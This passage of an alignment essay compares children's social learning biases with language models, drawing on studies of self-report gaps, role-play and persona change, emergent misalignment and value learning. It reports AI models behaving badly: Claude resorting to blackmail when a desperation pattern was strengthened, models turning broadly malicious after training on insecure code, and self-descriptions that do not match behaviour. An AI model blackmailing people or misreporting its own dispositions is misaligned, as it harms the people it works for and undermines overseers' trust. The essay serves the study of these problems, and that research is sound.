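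*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. All 25 models rejected a description of themselves as deferential. For nine of the models, human ratings supported their self-descriptions only on wordiness. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits went with less of the corresponding behaviour.

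A model may have the biases even if it can't describe them accurately, just as a four-year-old may prefer accurate speakers without being able to explain why. But because its self-reports are unreliable, developers can't find out whom it trusts by asking it.

### Playing a part

If a model's account of itself is an account of AI assistants in general, the assistant may be a role that the model plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recommends describing everything a chatbot does as role play, and uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate this. Unlike a person, who chooses an object and then answers questions about it, a language model doesn't choose anything and simply gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then has it generate that reply again, it will sometimes name a different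 object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of the model's character. At any point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. They think the base model has no "true authentic voice" behind these characters, and no beliefs or goals of its own. The game example is somewhat dated, because many current models write hidden reasoning in which they can note down an object and keep to it. But such a note normally lasts only as long as the conversation.

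People who play a part also have wishes of their own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a role-playing game in which Roberta plays a queen. The queen has her own character, but Roberta also wants to keep up the pretence and enjoy herself. If a language model has nothing corresponding to Roberta, a tendency to trust reliable people belongs only to the character it plays, and a different character might lack it.

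The strongest reply is that playing a character with a bias reliably enough amounts to having the bias. Suppose an assistant believed accurate sources over inaccurate ones in every conversation, whatever the format, and relied on them in its work. It would pass all the behavioural tests above, and a definition like Stalnaker's would give no reason to deny that it had the disposition. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between playing an agent and being one looks "a little moot" once the role-play has real effects, such as when the model sends emails. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) also draws little distinction between role-played and authentic beliefs in a conversational agent. It denies that such an agent has needs or desires, but suggests that a longer life and a lasting memory could narrow the gap.

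The character can change, which is a problem for this reply. A boy who plays a pirate for an afternoon will still ask his grandmother about animals, because the bias belongs to the boy. Claude, however, misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI another name. Further training can change a character more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* notes that xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" for a brief period, and describes shaping a model's character as more of an art than a science.

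In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes that people talk to a "quasi-agent" that has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and exists only in one conversation and its memory. A quasi-agent could have a real bias for as long as the conversation lasted. But a child's biases matter because they guide the child's learning for years, while each new conversation with a model brings a new quasi-agent.

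How deeply a character changes the model depends on how developers produce the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 historical figures, such as Darwin. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones using only the network's internal state. They then applied it to false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible aether. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

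After training on 300 answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B almost always identified itself as the historical figure. But its internal score for these false claims rose by only 0.05, and it defended them only 14% of the time when questioned. More thorough character training, based on a written account of the figure's outlook, raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended 62% of the claims.

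The largest rise, 0.28, came from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model broadly malicious. That figure is only roughly comparable with the others because it was measured on a different set of falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities. The classifier may also detect how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than what the model treats as true. Still, the results suggest that a model can go part of the way from playing a character to becoming one, and that a convincing performance is poor evidence of how far it has gone.

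Marks and colleagues found a preference that affected how a model predicted a user's words as well as the assistant's. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who was tossing a coin, cut off just before the result. If the coin landed heads, the assistant would solve a problem about dice, and if it landed tails, it would help to poison a city's water supply. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, although the coin was supposedly fair. Over many versions of the experiment, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Post-training had apparently changed the model's predictions for the user as well as for the assistant, but Marks and colleagues don't think such findings settle how far a model's preferences exist outside the assistant character.

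A similar approach could show whether a social learning bias belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. If a model played a pirate, a judge and a surly teenager, and believed accurate informants in all three parts, the bias would more likely be the model's. Guan's village provides a small example, since five of the six models still gave the better forecaster more credit on natural causes when they answered as a villager. Llama 3.3 70B did not.

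### From biases to values

Even a model that has the biases could use them only to find out what people value. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), by the psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, gives one reason to expect this. It describes language models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which help people pass on what they know. On this view, a model could contain information about whom to trust, as a library does, without trusting anyone itself.

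Yiu and colleagues distinguish passing on ideas from finding out whether they are true. Children do both, copying what an adult meant to do, often without the apparent mistakes, and also testing things for themselves. In one experiment, 42 children aged three to seven had to choose a substitute for the sleeve that protects a hand from a hot cup. The options included a coffee lid, which people associate with the sleeve, and a plant pot, which would work. On problems like this, the children chose the useful object 85% of the time. The language models tested, all from 2023 or earlier, did much worse and tended to choose objects like the lid. Models have improved a lot since then, so the result doesn't show what current models can do.

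The distinction is still useful for thinking about values. Many of the things children learn from a group, such as which hooks to use, are conventions, which only need to be copied faithfully. But Turiel thought that children learn why hitting is wrong partly from seeing someone cry. A learner that only repeated what people say about hitting would have no independent way to notice when a group was wrong about it.

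Steven Byrnes, who also wrote *Foom & Doom 2*, is more concerned with why people imitate at all. He thinks inborn social drives make them want to, especially when they admire someone. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he gives the example of a child who takes pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because the cool older children like them. Here the child's admiration for the older children comes before the new desire. A child could also start by simply loving the films, and that love could later become part of how the child sees itself.

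A language model imitates without any such desire. Byrnes thinks this imitation is the main reason today's models behave reasonably well, but he doesn't expect it to last, because human example will matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results. A model that is honest only because people usually are could lose the habit if training rewarded lies, whereas a child who has come to admire honest people has a reason to stay honest even when lying would benefit them. Byrnes therefore studies how developers might build something like human social drives directly into a future AI.

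*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) disputes such a sharp contrast, arguing that human values form in a fairly simple way, on principles not very different from those of current deep learning. If so, inborn drives may be less special than Byrnes supposes, and training could shape a model's values much as experience shapes a child's.

A more pessimistic argument is that text does pass on people's motives, including bad ones. Evolution shaped people to look after themselves and their relatives, so they usually cooperate when they get something in return. An employee and an employer, for example, may act as if they care about each other until the employee resigns or the employer makes them redundant. A model that learned from such people could pick up their deceit, laziness and greed along with their kindness. Social learning biases would not filter out the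 bad traits, since people also learn greed from those they admire. One proposed remedy is to add to pretraining a vast number of texts in which people remain as they are but AIs care only about people's welfare. The stories about well-behaved AIs that reduced blackmail in Anthropic's experiment were a small step in this direction.

Defenders of what some call alignment by default accept much of this but are more hopeful. Cosmos Institute argues that a network can't learn language without learning how people use it to promise, accuse, justify and excuse, so it absorbs their standards as it learns to predict them. Post-training then selects from these standards. The institute agrees that models inherit our faults as well as our virtues. It cites work on a pattern for desperation inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic traced largely to pretraining. Strengthening that pattern made the model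 resort to blackmail more often. But people also cut corners under pressure, and the institute suggests familiar remedies, such as clearer instructions, better review and rewards for admitting failure.

The essay also considers the objection that being able to play both a saint and a villain does not make an actor a saint. It replies that the model has at least absorbed the standards that make post-training work. This is a reasonable defence of the weak form of the substitution claim, but it does not establish the strong form, because someone still has to get the model to act on those standards and to keep doing so when circumstances change.

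The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the hopeful case more cautiously in an essay on whether AIs' motives will be too alien to be safe. Natural selection could not make people care directly about spreading their genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. A language model, however, learns the concepts of honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but having them so early makes its motives more likely to be built from them. Carlsmith adds that good behaviour has so far carried over fairly well to new situations, although he suspects the motives behind it are still quite strange.

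He also doubts that safety requires human-like motives. An image classifier doesn't have to recognize cats the way people do, as long as it labels enough pictures correctly, including unfamiliar ones. Similarly, a substitute for children's biases would not have to resemble them if it led models to learn the right lessons.

Emergent misalignment is an example of how this might work. A model trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it can become malicious in general, but it doesn't when the users in the same examples ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to how praising a child for bullying teaches the child to be a bully, while praising a child for playing a bully in a school play teaches the child to act. They attribute the difference to what the training examples imply about the assistant's character.

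What the model learns depends on what it already has, as it does for Alexander's child punished for stealing. The model seems to have knowledge about people, gathered from text, including what kind of person sabotages code without being asked. Because this knowledge is not a preference for some teachers over others, pretraining may guide learning in some of the ways a child's biases do without reproducing those biases.
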